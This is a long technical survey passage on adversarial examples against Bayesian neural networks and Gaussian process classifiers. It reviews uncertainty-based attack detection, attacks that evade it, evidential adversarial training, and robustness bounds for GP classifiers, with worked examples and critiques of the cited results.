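In 2017 several groups reported that uncertainty gives attacks away. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started from the idea that attacked images lie off the data manifold. They measured how much a dropout network's outputs varied over 50 passes, and how close the image's representation in the last hidden layer was to those of training images with the predicted label. The second score should catch images far from the class that the network assigns them to, and the first those that lie near it but in a region where the network is unsure. A simple classifier combining the two reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST. (The AUC is the chance that an attacked image scores higher than one that isn't, so guessing gives 50%.)

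*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) found that a dropout network's uncertainty separated attacked images from test images, but warned that much more research was needed. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, but only against FGSM on MNIST.

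The first reply came within months, when Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detection schemes from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' method, by choosing an attack loss suited to each one. They concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Dropout uncertainty held up better than the rest. Smith and Gal call it a partial exception, and the 2019 review's summary includes the lesson that randomness can force the attacker to make larger changes. This is some evidence for the Bayesian idea, but a detector that only forces larger changes can still fail against changes within the usual size limit.

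Smith and Gal then compared entropy and mutual information as scores for detecting attacks. Entropy is also high for ambiguous images, which aren't attacks. They blended pairs of MNIST digits by averaging either their pixels or their autoencoder codes. Averaging the codes gives realistic but ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information was high only for the pixel averages, which don't look like anything in the training data.

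They also explained why the variance score of Feinman and colleagues had worked. Replacing $\log p$ by $p-1$ in the formula for mutual information gives

$$I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})\;\approx\;\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_w\big[p(c\mid x,w)\big],$$

so the variance is a rough stand-in for the mutual information. For the two networks in the introduction that give class A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the sum of variances is 0.48 and the exact value is 0.637. The variance has the same weakness as well. Probabilities that average 0.99 can't have a variance above $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$.

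For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal used a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, with dropout before its final layer. The detector had to pick out attacked images from a set that also contained clean and noisy ones. With a budget of 5/255 the results were as follows:

| Attack on the dropout network | Share of labels changed | AUC, entropy | AUC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 0.563 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
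| Basic iterative method (repeated FGSM) | 0.900 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.917 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

The entropy column shows the expected side effect. Under the two strong attacks, an attacked image had lower entropy than a clean or noisy one more than 90% of the time, so a detector based on entropy would have rejected mostly the wrong images. Detection seemed workable with mutual information instead, although Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence.

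Feng and colleagues found that rejecting uncertain images had improved accuracy because of faults in the code. One fault made the noisy images nearly identical, so the networks hardly disagreed about them and they were easy to tell from attacked ones. After the faults were fixed, rejecting uncertain images no longer improved accuracy, and mutual information did no better than entropy. A stronger attack, which first made the network misclassify images with dropout off and then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on, cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector. It is unclear whether similar faults affected the AUCs of 0.63 and 0.77 that Gal and Smith reported for cats and dogs in their paper on ideal classifiers.

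### Attacks on a Gaussian process's uncertainty

The failures so far could all be due to dropout, which is a crude approximation. Gaussian process (GP) classifiers need much less approximation, and the first results with them were encouraging. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on GPs rejected adversarial examples in many cases.

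A year later the same four researchers reversed that conclusion. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest perturbation that satisfies two constraints:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\mathrm{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence is in the wrong class. The second constraint means that no threshold on the uncertainty can reject the attacked input and still accept the original. They chose a GP partly because its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, whereas a BNN's is so jagged that the search might fail.

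The attack succeeded on every input, though the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Hiding the uncertainty required little extra perturbation compared with an attack that aimed only for high confidence. The average perturbation grew from 0.029 to 0.030 on handwritten threes and eights and from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam emails, and did not change on ones and nines.

A GP with a distance-based kernel has high predictive variance only where an input is far from the training data relative to the kernel's length scale $\ell$. In the introduction's example with one noise-free observation, the variance a tenth of $\ell$ away is 1% of the prior variance. If an attacker can change the label within such a short distance, the variance can barely rise.

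The attacked inputs also fooled BNNs that were not used to construct them. On ordinary inputs, the BNNs were usually more uncertain when wrong than when right, but on these inputs the reverse was often true. Inputs that Grosse and colleagues made by attacking an ordinary network did not have this effect. The tasks were small, with two classes and a GP trained on only 750 examples, so the 100% success rate may not carry over to harder problems. But the experiment rules out dropout as the only cause.

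### A two-stage attack on BNNs

Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to modern BNNs. Their attack runs 40 steps of PGD to change the label, then another 40 to lower the entropy of the averaged prediction while staying within the original budget. It needs no true labels because the first stage moves away from the BNN's own prediction. In trials, it worked better than 80 steps aimed at the label alone or at a mixture of the two goals.

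They tested it on a set of inputs, half clean and half attacked, using the same networks and budgets as in their label tests. The table gives the average selective accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD on the label only | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational inference | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 |
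| MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.31 | 31.92 | 28.89 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational inference | 69.59 | 30.94 | 24.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

Rejection helps against FGSM, and every method scores well above 50%. FGSM leaves some labels right, so random rejection would also score above 50%, for example about 71% for function-space inference on MNIST. Against PGD on the label alone, every approximate method does much worse than random. The attack pushes the averaged prediction so far into the wrong class that the model assigns higher confidence to attacked images than to clean ones, so the detector rejects the clean ones first. The second stage usually makes this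 worse, and function-space inference on MNIST then scores close to the 15.3% minimum.

HMC on MNIST is an exception to Feng and colleagues' summary that all methods fail. It still scores 60.16%, which is better than random rejection but less than a third of the way from random to ideal. HMC also scores highest on FashionMNIST, but its 41.30% there is worse than random rejection. One would expect this ranking if a better approximation of the posterior gives more accurate uncertainty estimates.

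There are other possible explanations. The HMC network's small training set may alone have widened its posterior, and an attack that used more samples at each step might do more damage. The test also had no ordinary network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the Bayesian scores are better than the entropy of a single network's prediction.

### Disguising unfamiliar inputs

People also use BNN uncertainty to detect inputs unlike the network's training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Any label the classifier gives the shoe is wrong, so its uncertainty should be high. This works well when there is no attacker. On an even mix of digits and clothing, all four of Feng and colleagues' MNIST networks had an average selective accuracy of about 84%, close to the ideal 84.7%.

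They then perturbed only the pictures of clothing, using PGD to lower the entropy. The score fell to 47.16% for HMC, 20.01% for dropout and 15.45% for function-space inference. For CIFAR-10 networks shown photographs of house numbers, it fell from between 77% and 81% to about 15.3% for every method. This is the lowest possible score, because the detectors rejected essentially all the CIFAR-10 photographs before any of the perturbed house numbers.

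This attacker has an easier task than one who starts from a clean digit, because the input has no true label and the attacker can use any class on which the networks can agree. An attacker can also do the reverse and make a system reject inputs it would have labelled correctly. Feng and colleagues mention a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the uncertainty of correct predictions and lowers that of wrong ones, though it requires the true labels.

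### Training uncertainty to hold under attack

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) introduces evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), which trains the uncertainty itself against an attacker. It builds on evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs an amount of evidence $e_c\ge 0$ for each class $c$. Adding 1 gives the parameters $\alpha_c=e_c+1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives class $c$ the probability $\bar\pi_c=\alpha_c/S$, where $S=\sum_c\alpha_c$ is the total strength. With three classes, no evidence gives $\alpha=(1,1,1)$ and a probability of 1/3 for each class, while evidence of 97 for the first class alone gives it a probability of 0.98.

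The method is Bayesian mostly in form. The network predicts the counts $e_c$ from the image. Bayes' rule with a uniform prior would give the same Dirichlet distribution if we had observed many labels for the same input and $e_c$ were the number of times class $c$ came up. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, contrast predicting the counts with a standard Bayesian treatment, which would fit the Dirichlet parameters to data. They also list several studies that found evidential uncertainty inconsistent or misleading. The method has no posterior over weights, so it cannot measure disagreement between models. EV-AT also rejects inputs by the entropy of $\bar\pi$, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

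Its training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D(\log\alpha,\,\log\alpha^{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

The first part rewards evidence for the right class on clean images, through the term $-\log(\alpha_y/S)$, and penalises evidence for wrong ones. The second part uses a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an attack moves the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters. Training uses PGD to search for the perturbation that moves them most, then updates the network to reduce that movement.

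Sournac and colleagues justify the logarithms with a lemma. If an attack changes every $\log\alpha_c$ by at most $\rho$, it can raise or lower each $\alpha_c$, and also the strength $S$, by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$. Each class probability is $\alpha_c/S$, so it can change by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. The ratio of any two class probabilities has the same limit, so the attack can change the label only if the top class was at most $e^{2\rho}$ times as probable as the runner-up. For $\rho=0.1$ that factor is 1.22, so the label can change only when the top two classes were almost equally probable, and such predictions already have high entropy. A second lemma limits the variance of each class probability to $1/(4(S+1))$. A third limits how much the entropy can change. With ten classes and $\rho=0.1$, that limit is 0.31 nats, so an input whose entropy is further than that from the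 threshold stays accepted or stays rejected.

The detectors above rely on uncertainty rising under attack, whereas EV-AT aims to keep both the network's predictions and its uncertainty stable, so that the remaining errors are ones the network was already unsure about. The lemmas don't amount to a certificate, because nothing proves that $\rho$ is small for every perturbation within the budget. Training makes it small only for the perturbations that PGD finds.

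Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training. Their main score, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates. Lower is better. A network that is wrong on 40% of inputs scores 20% if it rejects inputs at random and 8% if it rejects all its errors first. The table shows results, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and one of four ways of varying the training images. TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are strong existing methods that penalise differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

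| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | AUGRC, PGD with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.42 | 52.07 | 12.20 | 15.54 |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.40 | 56.39 | 11.17 | 13.41 |
| IKL-AT | 82.67 | 55.85 | 12.14 | 14.06 |
| EV-AT | 87.37 | 56.49 | 10.42 | 13.14 |

EV-AT is best in every column, but its lead over TRADES-AWP in the last one is small. All four methods have a worse AUGRC under PGD than under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack causes more errors. This is probably because PGD alters every image, while AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when it fails to change the label. Under AutoAttack, the correct answers therefore all come from unaltered images, which makes them easy to tell from the errors.

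The lead does not hold in every comparison either. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest image variations, IKL-AT had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (30.77% against 27.83%) and a lower (better) AUGRC (24.57 against 26.34). More accurate networks were not always better at recognising their own errors. On CIFAR-10, averaged over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT was more accurate than standard adversarial training but had a slightly worse AUGRC. In one comparison, even TRADES-AWP had to reject 74% of attacked images to keep the error rate among accepted images to 5%.

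Sournac and colleagues tested with AutoAttack and with 20- and 100-step PGD, which are all designed to change the predicted label. None is designed to lower the entropy of a wrong answer, as the second stage of Feng and colleagues' attack is. This also makes it hard to judge EV-AT's most distinctive feature, its use of attacks on the evidence during training. Replacing these with ordinary label attacks slightly improved the AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images, from 6.67 to 6.38, but a test with label attacks would be expected to favour a network trained on them.

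## A bound on attack success from the distance between classes

Sournac and colleagues could test their method only against the attacks they chose to run. In *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples*, Maeshima and Otsuka (2024) give an upper bound on the probability that an attack on a Gaussian process classifier succeeds. The bound is meant to hold for every attack, and it depends only on the size of the perturbation, the kernel, and the distance from the original input to the nearest training point of the other class. They published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

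### A classifier that draws its label

Maeshima and Otsuka code the two labels as +1 and −1 and fit them by GP regression, assuming no noise. For a new input, the formulas from the introduction give a Gaussian prediction with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier draws one number from this Gaussian and outputs its sign. If the true label is +1, the classifier is wrong with probability $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the classifier outputs −1 in 16% of draws.

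The attack starts from a training point $x_1$ with label +1 and moves it to $x_*$. Let $x_2$ be the training point with label −1 that has the highest kernel value with $x_1$. If the kernel fades with distance, $x_2$ is simply the nearest point of the other class. The bound depends on three kernel values:

$$s=k(x_1,x_2),\qquad r=k(x_1,x_*),\qquad t=k(x_2,x_*).$$

A larger perturbation means a smaller $r$, so $r$ serves as the perturbation budget. The kernel value of a point with itself must be the same for every point, and we can set it to 1.

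The theorem also assumes that the other training points barely matter. At every position $x_*$ with the given $r$, the mean computed from the whole training set must be positive, and it must lie within some $\eta$ of the mean computed from $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone. (Maeshima and Otsuka write $\epsilon$ for $\eta$.)

With only two training points, the kernel matrix is easy to invert:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\s&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{-1}=\frac{1}{1-s^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-s\\-s&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

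Putting this into the GP formulas, with labels $(1,-1)$ and kernel values $(r,t)$, gives

$$\mu_2=\frac{r-t}{1-s},\qquad \sigma_2^2=1-\frac{r^2+t^2-2srt}{1-s^2}.$$

The mean is positive as long as the attacked input is more similar to $x_1$ than to $x_2$.

To get from two training points to the whole training set, Maeshima and Otsuka first show that an extra training point can only lower the predictive variance, since it subtracts a square times a positive number. (Their outline of the proof has this backwards, but the lemma in the appendix is right.) The two-point variance is therefore the largest possible. When the mean is positive, a larger variance makes a draw below zero more likely, so using the two-point variance can only overstate the attacker's chances. Lastly, they argue that among all positions with the same $r$, the one with the largest $t$ is the most damaging. For a kernel that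 depends on distance, that means moving straight towards $x_2$. The result is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong label})\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_2-\eta}{\sigma_2}\right)\;\le\;\frac12\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_2-\eta)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right),$$

provided that $\mu_2$ is larger than $\eta$.

Take the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs, and put the opposite points 3 apart, so that $s=0.011$. With $\eta=0$, moving $x_1$ straight towards $x_2$ gives these values:

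| Step | $r$ | $t$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound $\Phi(-\mu_2/\sigma_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.023 | 0.957 | 0.246 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.044 | 0.848 | 0.469 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.476 | 0.785 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 (midpoint) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.890 | 0.5 |

The bound is fairly sensitive to the other training points. If they can shift the mean by 0.1, the bound rises to about 0.0002 for a step of 0.25 and to 0.32 for a step of 1.

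The distance between the classes has only a modest effect on the bound here. For a step of 1, moving the opposite point from a distance of 3 to 4 lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.23, and removing that point lowers it only to 0.22. Most of the risk comes from the GP's uncertainty at a distance of 1 from $x_1$, which would be there without a second class.

### The most damaging direction

The last step of the 2024 proof contains a mistake. To show that a larger $t$ is always worse, Maeshima and Otsuka assume that $r<s$, meaning that the attacked input is less similar to its original than the original is to the other class. For a small attack, however, $r>s$. Their derivative shows that a larger $t$ is worse only while $r(r+t)<1+s$.

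This can make the bound false. Suppose the training set consists of two points from opposite classes, 1 apart, and the attacker may take a step of 0.25. Moving straight towards the other point gives a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the bound is 0.00001. Moving at about 50 degrees to that line gives a higher mean, 0.71, but also a higher standard deviation, 0.21, and the probability of a wrong label is 0.00036. This exceeds both the bound and its looser exponential form, which is 0.00006. The training points at both ends of the straight path keep the variance low, so the attacker is more likely to get a wrong label by leaving that path.

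The repair is to let $t$ take whatever value is worst. With $\eta=0$ and $2r^2>1+s$, a little algebra gives

$$\frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-r^2}-\frac{2}{1-s}}$$

in every direction. In the example the right-hand side is 3.38, which corresponds to the probability of 0.00036. If $2r^2\le 1+s$, the original argument works and the largest $t$ is the worst. The earlier example with points 3 apart is unaffected, because no step of 0.25 or more can reach a value of $t$ at which the argument fails.

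A second theorem extends the result from one training point to all of them. The closest pair of training points from opposite classes has the largest bound, provided the bound rises with $s$. Maeshima and Otsuka leave users to check this condition numerically, and their formula fails it for the kernel above. For a step of 0.25, the formula gives 0.00005 when the points are 3 apart, 0.00008 at 2 apart and 0.00001 at 1 apart, so the closest pair looks the safest. The repaired formula avoids this problem within its range, because the term $2/(1-s)$ grows with $s$ and lowers the ratio.

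### The ImageNet test

Maeshima and Otsuka tested the bound on 500 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels. They trained a separate GP for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes. The kernel was $a\exp(-d^2/b)$, with scale $a$ and width parameter $b$.

They attacked all 500 training images of one class in each pair by moving every image an $L_2$ distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class. This would change each of the 150,528 colour values by 0.026 if spread evenly. The mean distance to the nearest image of the other class was 89.72, so a typical attack covered about a ninth of that distance. They compared the probability of a wrong label under the full GP with the bound for every attacked image, taking $\eta=0$.

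The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the lowest value their formula can produce with the stated kernel and a step of 10.

| Scale $a$ | Width $b$ | Share of images obeying the bound | Largest bound in a pair of classes, averaged over pairs | Mean distance to the other class for images that broke the bound | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.96% | 0.210 | 23.59 | 0.500 |
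| 0.1 | 50 | 99.99% | 0.122 | 18.55 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 99.91% | 0.351 | 31.13 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 99.98% | 0.262 | 24.58 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 10 | 98.98% | 0.393 | 50.84 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 50 | 99.97% | 0.322 | 30.13 | 0.446 |

Of the 45,000 attacked images in each setting, about 460 broke the bound in the worst setting and about five in the best. Maeshima and Otsuka conclude that one can safely set $\eta$ to zero in practice.

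The stated settings can't have produced the reported results. With $a=1$ and $b=50$, an image moved by 10 has a kernel value of $e^{-2}=0.135$ with its original. If the other class is far away, the mean is 0.135 and the standard deviation is 0.991, which gives a bound of 0.446. Bringing the other class closer only raises the bound. The largest bound in any pair of classes should be at least 0.446, yet the reported average is 0.322, and the other five settings show the same contradiction. Perhaps the code scaled the distances or the kernel differently from the paper.

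It is therefore hard to tell how informative the bound was. If the settings were as stated, the test showed very little. At a typical distance of 89.72, the kernel value with $b=50$ is about $10^{-70}$, so most training images would be isolated from the other class and a two-point calculation would agree with the full GP. The classifier would also be close to guessing on any image 10 away from a training image, so a bound of 0.446 on an attack that changes its label there would not be very informative.

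The bound failed on the images closest to the other class, where a guarantee would be most useful. Maeshima and Otsuka attribute the failures to the influence of other training points, since $\eta$ is not really zero. In the setting where the average distance was 18.55, some failures must have a simpler cause, because a step of 10 takes an image at that distance past the midpoint, where the theorem doesn't apply.

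The test is also a weak search for counterexamples, because every attack moved straight towards the nearest image of the other class, which is the direction the formula already assumes to be the worst. The test didn't include directions that raise the variance faster, or directions in which several images of the other class together pull the mean down. Every attack also started from a training image, so the results don't measure robust accuracy on new images. An attacker who starts from a test image 0.5 away from $x_1$ and moves it by 0.5 can end up 1 away from $x_1$, so in the example with points 3 apart, the relevant bound is 0.27 instead of 0.035.

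### Unlucky draws and flipped means

Most users of a GP classifier would output the more probable label, which here is given by the sign of the mean. The theorem assumes that the mean stays positive everywhere the attacker can reach, so no attack on such a classifier can succeed. The theorem therefore only bounds the errors of a classifier that draws its label at random. The probability of such an error is below 0.5 whenever the mean is positive, so a bound of 0.446 improves on what the assumption already implies by only 0.054.

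The theorem assumes an answer to the harder question of whether an attacker can flip the mean. Verifying this assumption requires limits on the GP's prediction over the whole region the attacker can reach, which Cardelli, Roberts and Kwiatkowska (2021) compute. The assumption also qualifies Maeshima and Otsuka's claim that the bound holds regardless of how the data are distributed, a result they call surprising. They acknowledge that $\eta$ depends on the distribution and that they have not worked out the size of $\eta$.

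A larger variance raises the bound, which is the reverse of what the Bayesian argument for detection needs. Multiplying the kernel by 4 leaves the two-point mean unchanged and doubles the standard deviation. For a step of 1 in the example with points 3 apart, the bound rises from 0.27 to 0.38. Multiplying the kernel by 0.01 lowers it to less than one in a billion. Maeshima and Otsuka take the effect of the kernel's parameters as a sign that a good choice of kernel can mitigate attacks. This is misleading for the scale, at least, because changing the scale doesn't move the decision boundary. A smaller scale only makes the draws less random, and outputting the sign of the mean would remove the randomness completely.

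Once the attacker gets past the midpoint, a larger variance protects a classifier that can abstain. After a step of 2 in the same example, the mean is −0.476. With the original kernel, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.73, so a system that answers only above 0.9 would abstain. With the kernel multiplied by 0.01, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, and the same system would answer incorrectly.

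Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, bound this other kind of failure. They regard the main threat as an attacker who turns a confident classification into a confident wrong one, and their guarantee covers the whole input domain. Maeshima and Otsuka's theorem concerns a different event, although they describe it as a generalisation because it isn't tied to one kernel. A change to the kernel that improves one guarantee could weaken the other.

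Maeshima and Otsuka also hope to apply the theorem to very wide neural networks through their GP limit. They suggest that the bound could guide the choice of a more robust activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit), which helps to determine the kernel, but they have not tested this. One obstacle is that the theorem requires the kernel value of an input with itself to be the same for every input, including the attacked one, but in a wide fully connected network this value generally increases with the input vector's length. Another is that distant training points can have a lot of influence under such a kernel, so $\eta$ may be large.

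Their later work restricts where an attacked input can end up. Otsuka's *AIセキュリティの研究* ("Research on AI Security"), a summary of work in fiscal year 2025, describes projecting each input onto the data manifold before classifying it. Projection can make a classifier less accurate because it also alters ordinary inputs. Otsuka reports that an isometric (distance-preserving) autoencoder avoids this loss for GP predictions and makes them more robust, in theory and in experiments.

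## Guaranteed prediction ranges for Gaussian process classifiers

Maeshima and Otsuka assume that no attack can flip the mean of the Gaussian process (GP). Two other methods instead compute limits on a GP classifier's prediction over a whole region. One covers every possible input and counts how many features an attacker must change. The other computes the range of class probabilities inside a small box around a single input.

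Both start from the latent function, which is the GP's output before it is converted to a probability. With two classes, a latent value of 0 gives each class a probability of 0.5.

### Counting the features an attacker must change

In *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, the attacker has an $L_0$ budget, meaning they can set a few features to any value in their allowed range, as someone might by putting stickers on a road sign. The attack succeeds only if it changes a confident classification into a confident classification of the opposite class. Uncertain classifications don't count because a system can respond to them cautiously. For example, a self-driving car that is only 55% sure the light is green should stop.

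Smith and colleagues call an input confident if its latent mean lies beyond the 5th or 95th percentile of the training points. A fixed probability such as 95% would make a heavily regularised classifier look perfectly robust, because it never reaches 95% for any input. The drawback is that "confident" becomes relative. In one of their tests the two percentiles are only 0.321 apart, which corresponds to probabilities of about 46% and 54% if they are centred on zero. (They also put the latent distance between 5% and 95% at 2.94, which is half the correct value of 5.89, but the bound doesn't use this number.)

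The latent mean is again the weighted sum $\mu(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. Smith and colleagues mainly use the squared-exponential kernel, which is the kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$ from the introduction. It is a product of one factor per feature, so if only feature $d$ moves, from $p$ to $q$, the mean changes by

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[k(q,x_{i,d})-k(p,x_{i,d})\big]\;k(x^-,x_i^-),$$

where $x^-$ is the input without feature $d$. For each training point separately, Smith and colleagues replace $\alpha_i[\dots]$ by the largest value it can take. That removes $p$ and $q$ and leaves a sum of bumps over the other features, one bump per training point.

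They then bound the maximum of this sum by evaluating it on a grid and multiplying the largest value by $\exp(ms^2/8\ell^2)$ to allow for a peak between grid points, where $s$ is the grid spacing, $m$ the number of dimensions and $\ell$ the length scale. A grid is impractical in hundreds of dimensions, so they first project the points onto a few directions in which they vary most. Projection never moves points further apart, so it never lowers the maximum of a sum of positive bumps, and the bound stays valid. If a bump is negative, they merge it with a nearby positive one into a single bump that lies above the sum of the two.

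Treating each training point separately makes the bound too loose. Suppose four bumps of height 1 stand in a row with little overlap. Moving along the row can raise the mean by about 1, from a gap to a peak, but the method adds up the rises from all four bumps and gives a bound of 4. Smith and colleagues therefore cut the feature's range into slices. A move then starts in one slice, crosses some others completely, and ends in another. A bump in the middle of a crossed slice contributes almost nothing, since the move goes up one side and down the other. With three slices, the bound on a move from the first to the last falls below 1.5, but the computer has to check every pair of start and end slices.

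This gives a bound for each feature. Each bound holds from any starting point, so it still holds after the attacker has changed other features. The last step is to add up the largest bounds until the total reaches the distance between the two thresholds. If the three largest add up to less than that distance, the attacker must change at least four features.

An example in the 2019 preprint has three features and 200 training points in two clusters. The thresholds are at −2.03 and 1.94, so a confident flip requires a latent change of 3.97. Smith and colleagues searched over two features at once, which is slower than adding single-feature bounds but gives a tighter bound, and proved that changing two features can move the latent mean by at most 3.94. An attacker must therefore change all three features to cause a confident flip. The largest effect in a million random two-feature changes was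 3.49, so the true maximum is between 3.49 and 3.94. The guarantee would have failed if the bound had been 1% looser.

### Results on digits, credit and spam

On MNIST digits reduced to 8 by 8 pixels, Smith and colleagues compared a GP with logistic regression at telling threes from fives. Both used 100 training images and the 43 pixels that varied. With a length scale of 2, the GP was over 80% accurate and an attacker had to change at least three pixels. Logistic regression was about 70% accurate, and its guaranteed minimum was only two pixels. The logistic regression guarantee is exact, because changing a pixel can move the score by at most that pixel's weight, but the GP's is a lower limit, so the comparison may understate the GP's advantage.

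They also trained GPs to tell zeros from ones at full resolution, using 475 pixels:

| Length scale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change, at least | Latent distance between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 | 4.9 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 44 | 3.5 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 58 | 2.5 |

A guarantee of 76 pixels is impressive, but zeros and ones are one of the easiest pairs of digits to separate. The guarantee also depends heavily on the model's settings. For another zeros-and-ones model, with kernel settings chosen by maximum likelihood, the proved minimum was three pixels, and an attack succeeded by changing five. On a credit-approval dataset with 14 features, the guarantee was three features for the GP and one for logistic regression. On spam email, neither classifier had a guarantee against a confident flip from changing a single feature.

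The guarantee does not use the GP's variance. Averaging over the latent uncertainty moves a probability towards one half, so it can't create a confident prediction that the mean alone would not give, and the guarantee against confident flips still holds. Smith and colleagues also say that averaging shrinks every change in probability, which is not true in general. In the linear example from earlier, an attacker who leaves the mean at 3 but raises the variance from 0 to 16 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.75.

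They saw little benefit in using the variance because, with this kernel, the mean returns to zero far from the data. In their own attack, the standard method of setting the most influential pixels to their extreme values often pushed the image so far from the training data that the GP's classification became ambiguous, so they had to search for the best value of each pixel instead.

### Why more training points weaken the guarantee

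Every training point adds a bump, and the method uses the most favourable start and end within a slice for each bump separately. The more bumps there are, the more these starts and ends conflict, and the looser the bound becomes. Smith and colleagues reduce the number of bumps by using inducing points, a small set of stand-in inputs that summarise the training data. The four models in the table had 1,000 training images but only four inducing points. The guarantee then applies to the simplified classifier, not to the GP that it approximates.

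The credit data show how quickly the bound can deteriorate:

| Inducing points | Accuracy | Latent distance between thresholds | Largest change from one feature, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 2.28 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 82% | 1.94 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.33 | 70.77 |

With six or more inducing points, the method can't rule out that changing one feature will flip the classification. Smith and colleagues tested five million pairs of inputs and found that changing one feature was enough to do so in these models. The classifier had therefore become more fragile, and the bound of 70.77 may not be as loose as it looks. The researchers suggest that inducing points have to be closer together when there are more of them, which makes the latent mean steeper. More inducing points didn't always weaken the guarantee. On the harder task of separating the digits 0–4 from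 5–9, it reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points.

Using more slices tightens the bound without changing the classifier. For the credit model with four inducing points, the one-feature bound was 2.48 without slicing and 2.08 with six slices, which was just enough to guarantee two features. A hundred slices lowered it only to 1.88 and took 335 seconds instead of 53.

### The range of predictions inside a box

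Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, study the lowest and highest probabilities that a GP can give a class when an attacker can change each feature of one test input by up to $\gamma$. This problem is narrower than a domain-wide guarantee, which has to hold for the worst starting point anywhere. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extend the 2020 method to more kernels, to regression and to sparse GPs, which use inducing points.

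The method first bounds the latent mean over a box of allowed inputs. Each kernel value depends on the squared distance between the input and a training point. This distance has a limited range over the box, so one straight line can bound the kernel's curve from below and another from above. To bound the mean from below, the method uses the lower line for training points with positive weight and the upper line for the rest. The weighted sum of these lines is a quadratic function of the input without products of different features, so the method can minimize it exactly, one feature at a time.

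For example, let the mean be the sum of two bumps, $e^{-(x+1)^2/2}+e^{-(x-1)^2/2}$, and let the box be the interval from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 1.135, at either end. Adding the lowest value of each bump gives only 0.27, because those values occur at opposite ends. The straight lines give 0.74, because both are evaluated at the same $x$. Cutting the interval in half and drawing new lines in each half raises the bound to 1.05, and using quarters raises it to 1.12.

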